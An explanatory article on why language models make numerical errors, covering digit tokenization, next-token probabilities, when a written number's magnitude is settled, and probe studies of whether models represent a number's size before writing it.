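# Why autoregressive language models make numerical errors: digit-by-digit generation, decimal placement and magnitude

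## How a language model writes a number

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They produce numbers the same way they produce words, and some of the numbers are wrong. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the product of 127 and 82 and told it to answer with only the integer. It answered 10314, but the correct product is 10414. The model got every product right when both factors were 126 or smaller.

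The wrong answer correctly has five digits, begins with 10 and ends with 14. Only the third digit is wrong, which makes the answer about one per cent too small. A dropped zero or a misplaced decimal point makes a number wrong by a factor of ten or more, even if every other digit is correct.

A language model writes a number from left to right, so it produces the leading digits before the text shows how long the number will be. One explanation for numerical errors, the late-magnitude explanation, is that these digits may be wrong if the model hasn't yet determined the number's size when it writes them. Judging this explanation requires knowing what units a model writes in and how it produces the next one.

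### Tokens and their probabilities

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a numeric ID from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model works with these IDs rather than with letters. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Tokenizers differ a good deal, though. For example, *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in early versions of Meta's Llama.

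At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one, giving token i a probability of e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the model again. This token-by-token process is called autoregressive generation, and *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual way models produce numerical answers.

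Take a model that writes one digit per token, and a question whose answer is 4700. The probability that the model writes exactly this number is a product with one factor per step:

p(4700) = p(4) · p(7|4) · p(0|47) · p(0|470) · p(end|4700)

The upright bar means "given", so p(7|4) is the probability of a 7 once the model has written the 4. Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the formula leaves out. The last factor is needed because a number is complete only when the model writes something that does not continue it, such as a space, a full stop or the special token that closes the reply. The following calculation uses invented probabilities.

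| Written so far | Next token | Probability | Product up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| 47 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.684 |
| 470 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.616 |
| 4700 | end | 0.90 | 0.554 |

Each step has a probability of at least 0.80, but the model produces the whole number only a little more than half the time. The remaining probability goes to other numbers. If the model gives 0.06 to ending the number after 470, then 470 as a complete answer has probability 0.684 × 0.06, or about 0.04. If it gives 0.05 to a third zero after 4700, another 0.03 goes to numbers that begin with 47000. Multiplying the probabilities reduces accuracy most for long numbers. At 0.99 per digit, the model would write a hundred-digit number correctly about 37 times in 100.

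Two common ways to turn a distribution into an answer are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which in the example gives 4700 every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question would yield 4700 in about 55 runs out of 100 and 470 in about four. Researchers like greedy decoding because it gives one answer per question. Sato used it, and so did Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) in *Close enough?*, which tested small open models on nearly 17,000 multiplications. Greedy decoding is not always available. Desyatirikov (2026) reports in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that users cannot set the sampling parameters of the Claude models in that study.

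Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable complete number. If the first digit is 1 with probability 0.55 and 9 with probability 0.45, greedy decoding writes the 1. It does this even when the probability after 1 is spread across continuations so that no complete number beginning with 1 has a probability above 0.3, while a single number beginning with 9 has a probability of 0.4.

The model learns these probabilities in training. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. The 0.80 for the 7 above therefore gives a loss of −ln 0.80 ≈ 0.22, regardless of which wrong digits received the other 0.20.

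### Digits as tokens

A tokenizer's design determines how much of a number fits into one token, and developers have changed that design over time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used plain byte pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The merging produced the number tokens without anyone choosing them. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, point out that 710 might have a token of its own while 711 had none, so the tokenizer could split two numbers of the same length quite differently.

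Most current models for which there is evidence use one of two more regular schemes. Some use one token per digit. Others have a token for every string of one, two or three digits (10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 tokens). They split a run of digits into groups of three from the left, and any one or two digits left over form the last token.

| Numeral | One token per digit | Groups of three from the left |
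|---|---|---|
| 4700 | `4` `7` `0` `0` | `470` `0` |
| 47000 | `4` `7` `0` `0` `0` | `470` `00` |
| 4,700 | `4` `,` `7` `0` `0` | `4` `,` `700` |
| 0.0047 | `0` `.` `0` `0` `4` `7` | `0` `.` `004` `7` |

People group digits in threes from the right, so the left-to-right split of 4700 looks odd to them. Adding commas makes the tokens follow the same right-to-left grouping, because each comma is its own token and separates the digits on either side. Singh and Strouse added commas to numbers given to older GPT models, which raised the models' accuracy on addition problems.

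When digits are grouped in threes, the product for 4700 shrinks to three factors, p(470) · p(0|470) · p(end|4700), and the first token fixes three digits at once. If GPT-5.2 splits digits into tokens as its predecessor GPT-5 does, the opening error was in the first token, because the model wrote `103` `14` instead of `104` `14`.

OpenAI publishes the tokenizer for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so the way these models split numbers is publicly known. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, describes the tokenizer as splitting a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits forming a shorter last group. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight models and the newer Llama versions also have a token for every one-, two- and three-digit number.

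The evidence on Anthropic's Claude is less direct. Claude 2.1 still used plain byte pair encoding in 2023, according to Singh and Strouse. For later models, researchers have relied on an Anthropic service that reports how many tokens a text contains. Bie and colleagues sent it numbers of growing length for Claude Opus 4.1 and found that a number with d digits takes d/3 tokens, rounded up. Desyatirikov repeated the exercise in September 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on up to the fortieth. This is good evidence that digits are grouped in threes, but weaker evidence of whether the grouping starts from the left or the right, because 4700 is two tokens whether it is split as `470` `0` or `4` `700`. Desyatirikov interprets the counts as grouping from the start of the number, but concedes that they cannot rule out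 splits that move as the number grows.

Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma models use one token per digit, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, which Bolton and colleagues tested in 2026. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen use one token for 9, two for 10 and three for 100, whereas Llama 3 uses a single token for each of these numbers. Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 appears to work like Gemma, since Bie and colleagues found that its reported token count rises by exactly one for every added digit.

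### Size, digits and place

In scientific notation, 4,700 is 4.7 × 10^3 and 0.0047 is 4.7 × 10^−3. Both have the same mantissa, 4.7, which is the significant digits without their scale. They differ in order of magnitude, the exponent of the leading digit, which for a number y is floor(log10|y|). The logarithm of 4,700 is about 3.67, which rounds down to 3, and the logarithm of 0.0047 is about −2.33, which rounds down to −3. The exponents are six apart, so the numbers differ by a factor of a million.

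Order of magnitude in this strict sense changes at every power of ten, so a number can be roughly the right size and still have the wrong order of magnitude. Sato asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, for 34 × 29 and got 1006 instead of 986. The error is only two per cent, but the order of magnitude is 3 instead of 2. A model that wrote 470 for 4700 would have the correct mantissa but be off by 90 per cent.

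A digit's place value is the power of ten it stands for, such as thousands for the 4 in 4,700 and thousandths for the 4 in 0.0047. Place value is easy to get wrong when decimals have different lengths. The 9 in 5.9 means nine tenths and the 11 in 5.11 means eleven hundredths, so 5.9 is larger even though 11 is larger than 9. In 2025, users of OpenAI's developer forum reported that one version of GPT-5 kept failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79). One user ran it 50 times and got four correct answers, according to the thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*. Another reported that the same model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. The extra zero gives both decimals the same number of digits without changing the value. This looks like a place-value error, though a user's forum report is weak evidence of what happened inside the model.

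Termination occurs when the model ends a number instead of writing another digit. It corresponds to the "end" factor in the product above. The effect of ending too early depends on the number. Ending 4700 one digit early gives 470, a tenth of the intended value, while ending 0.0047 one digit early gives 0.004, which is about 15 per cent too small but has the right order of magnitude.

### Written reasoning, tool calls and probes

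The examples so far concern answers that a model gives almost immediately. Models make far fewer errors when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave leading models 220 problems at the end of October 2026 and let them reason at length. The problems were sums of numbers with up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. They failed only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. When Bie and colleagues told the models of 2025 to write only the answer, most made errors on sums of 20-digit numbers. Those models are a generation older, so reasoning does not explain the whole gap. Numerical errors now occur mainly in direct answers, in small models and with very long numbers.

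In a tool call, the model writes an instruction for another program, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter, which does the computation outside the network and returns the result as text. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes GPT-5 solving the equation from the forum this way, with a few lines of Python. Bie and colleagues saw Gemini 2.5 Pro make errors even when it had access to Python, because it either did not run any code or miscopied the output.

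A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used probes to predict a number's remainder after division from the internal vector that represents the number's token in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The numbers ranged from 0 to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is complete agreement, the probes scored 99.4 for division by 2 and 99.9 for division by 10, but did no better than chance for division by 3. A good score means that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can read. Other experiments are needed to find out whether the language model uses that information, such as altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

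## When the size of a written number is settled

Suppose a model that writes one digit per token has written 47 so far. If the number ends here or continues with a decimal point, its value is at least 47 and below 48. One more digit puts it between 470 and 480, two more put it between 4,700 and 4,800, and so on without limit. In interval notation, where a square bracket includes the endpoint and a round one excludes it, the prefix 47 allows

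[47, 48) or [470, 480) or [4700, 4800) or …

Once a model has written the digits 47, the number's mantissa must be between 4.7 and 4.8, so it is known to within about two per cent. The order of magnitude is at least 1, and each further digit raises that minimum by one. It becomes definite when the model writes something other than a digit, such as a space or a decimal point.

This makes it harder to measure the probability a model assigns to a particular number. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, point out that the probability of a 1 followed by a 2 covers 12 and also everything in [120, 130), [1200, 1300) and so on. They therefore ended every number in the prompt with a fixed terminal token, such as a line break, and included that token's probability in the product. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) handles the same problem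 for percentages, where 10 is also the beginning of 100, by counting a 10 only if no digit follows. After a decimal point the ambiguity disappears, because a prefix such as 1.0 covers the single interval [1.0, 1.1) and more digits only narrow it.

When all numerals have the same width, each digit's place value is known as soon as it is written. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, pad every number with leading zeros to the same length. A three-digit numeral that starts with 44 must be between 440 and 449, and the model doesn't have to choose when to stop because the number always ends after the third digit. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, describe such numerals as a tree in which each digit selects a branch. With binary digits after the point, the sequence 0, 1, 1 narrows the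 interval [0, 1) to [0, 1/2), then [1/4, 1/2), then [3/8, 1/2). But someone has to fix the range in advance, and values outside it can't be written.

The same difference causes a sorting problem in databases. When numbers are sorted as text, 10 comes before 9. *decimalInfinite* (Fourny, 2015) notes that plain binary numerals do not keep their numerical order in such a sort, while numerals padded to equal length do. In a five-digit field, 47, 470 and 4700 become 00047, 00470 and 04700, so the leading zeros indicate each number's size at the start.

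Numbers with the same number of decimal places can still differ in width. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) keeps two decimal places and drops the decimal point as redundant, so 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become 12, 123, 1230 and 12300, which all begin with 12. Dropping the point also means that the size is settled later. In 12.3, the point settles it after two digits, but in 1230 it is settled only at the comma that separates the number from the next value. The method scales large values down to save tokens, but deliberately leaves some values with an extra digit so that the model sees changes in length and can reproduce them.

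### Notations that fix the size earlier or later

The table shows when the order of magnitude becomes definite in several notations, assuming one digit per token.

| Written form | What makes the order of magnitude definite | Digits before that, ignoring leading zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4700 | the end of the number | 4 |
| 4700.25 | the decimal point | 4 |
| 4,700 | the end of the number | 4 |
| 4.7e3 | the exponent | 2 |
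| 4.7 million | the word "million" | 2 |
| 04700, always five digits | the 4 | 0 |
| 0.0047 | the 4 | 0 |
| exponent first, then 4700 | the exponent | 0 |

Small decimals are the clearest exception to the idea that a number's size is settled late. In a number that begins 0.004, the "0." puts the value below 1, each zero after the point lowers that upper limit by a factor of ten, and the 4 places the value in [0.004, 0.005). A model can still write one zero too many or too few, which again makes the result wrong by a factor of ten. But it makes that mistake before writing any significant digit, so the cause cannot be that it chose the leading digits too early.

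A thousands separator only partly settles how long a number will be. After "4," the number must have three more digits, or six, or nine, and so on, and one group too many or too few makes the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, objects that commas only group digits, so a group such as 123 may still stand for 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000. Her proposal, which she has not yet tested, adds a marker to every group and turns 1234567 into 1m 234k 567, where the m shows that exactly six digits follow. The possible lengths also depend on the convention. Indian notation groups digits in twos above the last three, so the first comma may be followed by three, five or seven digits, and so on.

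In 4.7e3 and "4.7 million", the scale comes after the mantissa. The decimal point therefore doesn't always settle a number's size in ordinary text, since a model that has written 4.7 may still continue with "million". Some formats designed for numerical prediction also put the scale last. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes one that writes 1.23 as `+` `1` `2` `3` `E-2`, meaning 123 × 10^−2.

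Other formats put the exponent first. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) writes 72.5 as `+` `-` `1` `7` `2` `5`, which is a plus sign for the number, an exponent of −1 and the digits 725. Because there are always three digits, the exponent settles the number's size before any of them is written. The exponent needs a fixed length too, because otherwise one that begins with 1 could be 1 or 12. Fourny's encoding instead allows exponents of any length by starting each one with a run of identical bits whose length equals the number of binary digits that follow. *NumeroLogic* (Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler format that puts the number of digits first, so 42 becomes 2:42.

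Three-digit tokens change when a number's length is settled. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, a model that writes `47` as its first token has ended that run of digits. It could in principle add `00`, but its training text contains no such split. A first token of `470` leaves 470, 4700 to 4709, 47000 to 47099 and longer numbers open. If the next token is `0` or `00`, it sets both the remaining digits and the length, while `000` adds three digits and leaves the length open. The model makes a separate choice to stop only when the number of digits so far is a multiple of three.

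*IGC* (2025) describes a drawback of grouping digits from the left in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The fourth digit from the left is always in the second token, but which token holds the thousands digit depends on the length of the whole number. The paper calls this "non-local information" and describes it as much harder to learn.

### The choice to stop

For a whole number written digit by digit, let h_k be the probability that the number ends after k digits, given that it has got that far. To produce exactly n digits, the model must continue after each of the first n − 1 digits and then stop:

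P(length n) = h_n · ∏_{k<n} (1 − h_k)

The symbol ∏ stands for the product of (1 − h_k) for every k below n. Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) built an early model of this kind in *Numeracy for Language Models*. It wrote numerals using only the ten digits, a decimal separator and an end symbol.

In general, h_k is an average. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) defines the probability that a text ends at a given step by averaging over all texts that could have reached that step, weighting each by its probability. For numbers, h_3 averages over 470, 123, 999 and every other three-digit beginning. For one particular beginning, h_3 is the probability the model gives to ending there. The paper also proves that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, eventually ends its text with probability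 one, though possibly in the wrong place.

In the 4700 example, if the model has a 1 per cent chance of stopping wrongly after each of the first three digits and a 97 per cent chance of stopping correctly after the fourth, it writes a number of the correct length with probability 0.99^3 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941. About 3.0 per cent of answers are too short and 2.9 per cent are too long. Each missing or extra digit changes the size by a factor of about ten, whereas a wrong digit can cause a much smaller error, such as writing 4800, which is about 2 per cent too high. At the same rates, a ten-digit number would have the correct length 88.6 per cent of the time.

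These rates are invented, and real models can do much better on length. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, additions whose answers have more digits than either of the numbers added, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The model got fewer than one in ten right, but only 0.5 per cent of its answers had the wrong length or contained no valid number, so nearly all its wrong answers had the right length.

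A model still has to learn when to stop, and learning this can interfere with the rest of its output. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained to predict the end of a sequence with networks trained without an end symbol, forcing both to write to the correct length. On a bracket-closing task, the networks without the end symbol coped well with sequences ten times longer than any in training. They also did 40 per cent better on a test of translating commands into sequences of actions. Learning to predict the end had made the other networks worse at unfamiliar lengths. Neither task involved writing numbers, so the results are evidence only that such interference can happen.

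### Open in the text, decided in the model

The stopping formula holds whether a model computes the length early or late. If it computes before the first digit that the answer has four digits, h_1, h_2 and h_3 will be close to 0 and h_4 close to 1. The values will be the same if it instead computes at each step whether to continue and is right every time.

Even when a model is uncertain about a number's length, its outputs and their probabilities alone do not show when it chose that length. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 4700 and 47000. It could choose the length at random first and then write the digits that fit, or it could write 4700 and only then choose at random between stopping and adding a zero. Both methods give the same probability for each number and for every next token.

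The text written so far can leave a number's size open even when the model's internal state already determines it. For example, when a model is writing the year 1789 from memory and has produced "17", the text could still continue as 170 or 17,000, but the model's internal state may already determine the remaining digits.

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) write that placing the decimal point and ending the number, which determine the order of magnitude, "often occur late in the decoding process", particularly for large magnitudes. They use this to explain why it might be hard to read a complete number from a model's activations before it writes anything. They did not measure how late these decisions come or whether lateness causes errors. They chose Llama-2-7B for their main experiments because it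 uses one token per digit, so larger numbers take more tokens and the task becomes harder. The size of a large whole number is settled late in the written text, but it is doubtful that this is true inside the model, since their probes identified the order of magnitude before the first digit in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Schwartz and colleagues had made a stronger claim two years earlier, that a model reading or generating a digit lacks information about its place value until it has processed the entire number. This is a real limitation for reading, because each token can draw only on earlier tokens. When a model reads the 4 of 4700 in a prompt, the preceding text may not indicate how many digits follow. But when a model writes an answer, it has already read the question. If the question is 50 × 94, the prompt contains everything needed to work out that the answer has four digits. Whether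 the model does so before it writes the 4 has to be tested empirically, because the notation doesn't determine it.

### Four premises

The late-magnitude explanation combines claims about notation, models and errors. It needs four premises:

1. The notation leaves the order of magnitude open while the model writes the leading digits.
2. The model has not determined the order of magnitude when it starts to write.
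3. The resulting errors are errors of magnitude, such as a missing zero or a misplaced decimal point.
4. Settling the magnitude earlier removes these errors.

The first premise is true of whole numbers of 10 or more written one digit per token, and of notations that put the scale last. It is only partly true of numbers written with commas or three-digit tokens, and false of small decimals and fixed-width numerals. The explanation therefore accounts for a dropped zero in 4700 but not in 0.0047, although the two mistakes look alike.

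The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If a model has determined a number's size before it starts writing, a prefix that leaves the size open does no harm by itself. The model may still stop in the wrong place, but that would be a failure to produce the size it had already determined.

The third premise is about the order of magnitude. Even a small error can change it, as in Qwen's answer of 1006 instead of 986. GPT-5.2's answer of 10314 instead of 10414 has the right order of magnitude, so the explanation does not predict this kind of error.

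The fourth premise could be true even if the second is false. A digit count written at the start remains in the text as input to every later step, which might prevent mistakes even in a model that had represented the right length from the start. An early exponent also doesn't guarantee a sensible size, since one wrong exponent token can cause a larger error than mistakes in all the digits after it. Song and Bahri warn that a model using an exponent-first format can occasionally produce an enormous outlier, even when the true values all lie within a limited range, because some tokens affect the result far more than others.

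## Whether the model knows the size before it starts writing

Researchers can test the second premise by applying probes to a model just before it writes the first digit. A model is a stack of layers, each of which computes new activations for every token. The activations at the last token of the prompt produce the probabilities for the first digit, so they are the natural place to look for the order of magnitude.

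### The next number in a series

Piskorz and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave Llama-2-7B comma-separated series of numbers and let it continue them. Each series ended in a comma, so the model's next token began a new number. Their probe received the activations at that comma from the last eight of the model's 32 layers.

The series came from sine waves, bell-shaped curves, random noise and similar functions. They were 3 to 40 values long and covered four ranges, from ±1 up to ±10,000. The combined set held about 66,000 series, balanced across orders of magnitude. For each series, the researchers recorded the model's greedy continuation and the mean and median of 100 random samples. They trained the probe to predict these three numbers, so its target was what the model would write, whether or not that was correct.

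Targets that run from thousandths to thousands are awkward for an ordinary probe, because the largest numbers dominate the training. Piskorz and colleagues split the task in two. A classifier chooses the order of magnitude from a fixed list, and a second network estimates the number divided by that power of ten. For 4,700, the correct outputs are 3 and 4.7. Each part has its own loss:

L_order = −ln p(m)

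L_value = (r − y/10^m)²

Here y is the target number, m is its order of magnitude, p(m) is the probability the classifier gives to m, and r is the scaled value that the second network estimates for the classifier's most likely exponent. The researchers trained the classifier first, then froze it while training the second network. The final estimate is a weighted average over the three most likely exponents. In a made-up example, if the classifier gives 0.9 to exponent 3 and 0.1 to exponent 2, and the scaled value is 4.7 in both cases, the estimate is 0.9 × 4,700 + 0.1 × 470 = 4,277.

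The classifier's accuracy, given earlier as more than 90 per cent, holds for each of the three targets. The researchers tested how much finer detail the activations hold on the series between −1 and 1. The probe's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences, was 0.006 for the model's mean and 0.015 for its greedy answer. Repeating the last value of the series gave errors of 0.087 and 0.109, and using the average of the series gave 0.035 and 0.065. The square roots of the probe's errors show that it was typically off by about 0.08 for the mean and 0.12 for the greedy answer. The probe therefore recovered the size and roughly the first decimal, while the model wrote these numbers to several decimal places.

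The greedy answer was the hardest to predict. Piskorz and colleagues suggest this is because it results from writing digit by digit and doesn't correspond to any simple property of the model's distribution over numbers.

A second probe predicted the spread of the samples by estimating seven quantiles, the values below which given shares of the samples fall. These quantiles define intervals that should contain 50, 90 and 95 per cent of the samples. Across the four ranges, the intervals contained 48.2 to 52.7, 90.5 to 91.3 and 95.4 to 96.1 per cent respectively. So the model's activations also reflect how much its sampled values vary.

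The researchers then compared the probe's and the model's predictions with the true next value, again on the series between −1 and 1. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Prediction | Probe, before writing | Model, after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.0652 | 0.0668 |
| Mean of 100 samples | 0.0562 | 0.0555 |
| Median of 100 samples | 0.0561 | 0.0553 |

Repeating the last value had an error of 0.1226, and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, had an error of 0.0717. The model's greedy answer had an error about 20 per cent higher than the mean of its samples. One reading of the probe was as accurate as the mean of 20 to 25 samples and took 0.034 seconds, compared with 1.59 seconds to generate a single sample.

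The written numbers aren't clearly worse than the probe's, as they would be if digit-by-digit writing often spoiled numbers that the model had right beforehand. But this comparison covers only numbers between −1 and 1, which begin with "0.", so their size is clear early. It doesn't cover large whole numbers, where the late-magnitude explanation should matter most.

The probe did less well on real data. Piskorz and colleagues collected about 45,000 series from 31 datasets, including air passenger numbers and US births. A probe trained on a random 80 per cent of them produced 90 per cent intervals that contained 88.5 per cent of the model's samples. The figure fell to 82.1 per cent when the training data excluded the test datasets, and to 67.7 per cent when the probe was trained only on synthetic series. The model's samples for the real series ranged from thousandths to 10^13, while those for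 the synthetic series stopped at 10,000, and the researchers suspect that this difference in scale is the main cause. The 88.5 per cent result shows that the activations contain the information for real series too, but the drop shows that a probe trained on one kind of series doesn't work reliably on another.

### When the context gives the size away

Neighbouring values in a series are usually of similar size, so a probe could do well by reading the size of the last value. The number of decimal places was a further clue, because Piskorz and colleagues used four for series between −1 and 1, three for those up to ±10, two for those up to ±1,000 and one for those up to ±10,000. They don't report how often guessing the last value's exponent would have been right, so it is unclear how much of the 90 per cent could be explained by copying that exponent.

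Copying the last number in a series can score very well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested series whose steps lay between −9 and 9 and eventually began to repeat. The model's predictions accounted for 99.58 per cent of the variance in the correct answers, yet they missed by 4.27 on average, compared with about 5 for copying the last number.

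The same study also found that the model does more than copy. The researchers used activation patching, which inserts activations from one run of a model into another. They inserted activations from 100 series that the model had continued correctly into a run on a flat series, in which every number was 100. This raised the probability of 100 plus the step from the original series. The model had evidently looked up a step and added it to the latest number. All these numbers were single tokens, so the experiment doesn't test how a model handles later digits.

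The objection about context is also limited, because if the context reveals the size, the model can have that information before it starts writing, and the second premise is still false in that case. It is uncertain whether the result also holds for answers whose size the model has to calculate.

Addition is a better test of this. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) asked two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B for sums of numbers with two to ten digits. They trained linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the logarithm of the model's own answer from the last input token. The predictions correlated strongly with the answers, but fewer than half came within 1 per cent.

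The two numbers in each question always had the same number of digits, so their sum had either that many digits or one more. Because the answers ranged from two to eleven digits, a probe that detected only the length of the inputs would still show a high correlation. About 60 per cent of such sums have the extra digit, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the probe correctly predicted whether a sum had it. Their result therefore shows that the model represents the approximate size of a sum before writing it, but not that it represents the exact number of digits.

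*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined activations just before a model answered three-digit additions and found that they formed clusters according to the hundreds digit of the correct sum. Every correct sum had three digits, so this result doesn't show whether the model knew how many digits the answer would have before it started writing.

### Magnitude, digits and digit count

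More evidence comes from numbers that a model reads. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number's value from the activations at its last token, in models with seven to eight billion parameters. On synthetic questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10^2, the best probe for Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3 per cent. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was 19.06 per cent, and the probe explained only about half the variance in the logarithms (R² = 0.51).

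Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the 2.3 per cent figure depends on the narrow format of the questions. Probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, with R² falling to 0.56 in one direction and 0.34 in the reverse. A single probe worked on both notations only when it was trained on both. The median error on scientific papers, 19 per cent, is therefore a better guide to ordinary text. An error of that size usually leaves the order of magnitude intact, but half the errors were larger.

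Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store a number as separate digits. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, but they say a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When they gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit. If the model added whole values with a little noise, its wrong answers should mostly be close to the correct sum.

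Their probes place each digit t on a circle, at the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)), so 9 is next to 0. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, these probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because finding one position out of 2,000 takes far more precision than finding one out of ten.

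Later probes recovered whole values well. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports almost perfect decoding from embeddings, the vectors a model starts from when it processes each token, except in OLMo 2 32B. The method looks for wave patterns that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. The circle for the units digit is one such pattern, repeating every ten numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave patterns across the layers of six models when the numbers appeared in ordinary sentences. Whether a model seems to store digits or whole values therefore depends partly on the probe.

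A model that stores a number as separate digits can still represent its size. If its activations represent eight hundreds, three tens and three units, the highest nonzero place gives the order of magnitude. An answer of 633 instead of 833 is off by 200 but has the right order of magnitude. Llama 3 has a single token for each of these numbers, so it produced all three digits in one step, and the error cannot have come from writing the first digit before determining the number's length.

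A model's activations reflect how many digits a number has as well as how large it is. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The distances followed differences in logarithms, so 10 and 100 were about as far apart as 1 and 10. Logarithmic size accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distance, and the number of digits accounted for another 8 to 15 per cent.

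*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, a companion study of six models, found that the scale is stretched where the digit count changes. In all six, numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 lay further apart than their logarithms predict. The effect was about 4 to 13 times stronger at 100 than at 10. Where the digit count stays the same, it was absent around 15 and slight around 150. It also appeared in Llama 3, which uses a single token for each number on either side of these boundaries, so a change in the number of tokens can't be the whole cause.

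This stretching weakens the second premise, because the activations mark the points where a whole number's digit count changes, and its order of magnitude is that count minus one. However, both of Cacioli's studies used numbers that were already in the prompt, so the model had seen their full length.

### A readable size may go unused

Yuchi and colleagues gave each model one worked example, then asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger. The models' written answers were far less accurate than a probe that read the comparison from the activations. The table shows the percentage of correct comparisons for the written answers, the probe, and the written answers after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

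| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |

Guessing would score 50. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, answered 94.2 per cent correctly.

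Much of this gap arose because the models, which already encoded the numbers' sizes, hadn't learned the task from a single worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always chose the second number, which was the correct answer in that example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the example's numbers, Llama-2-7B always chose the first. More examples helped every model. The probe had 8,000 training questions, and once the models had trained on the same questions, their average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the probes.

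Mistral-7B-Instruct's results in Cacioli's two studies also varied with the form of the question. In one, the model scored 50 per cent on questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, because its answers depended only on the order of the options. In the other, it got at least 99.9 per cent of such comparisons right.

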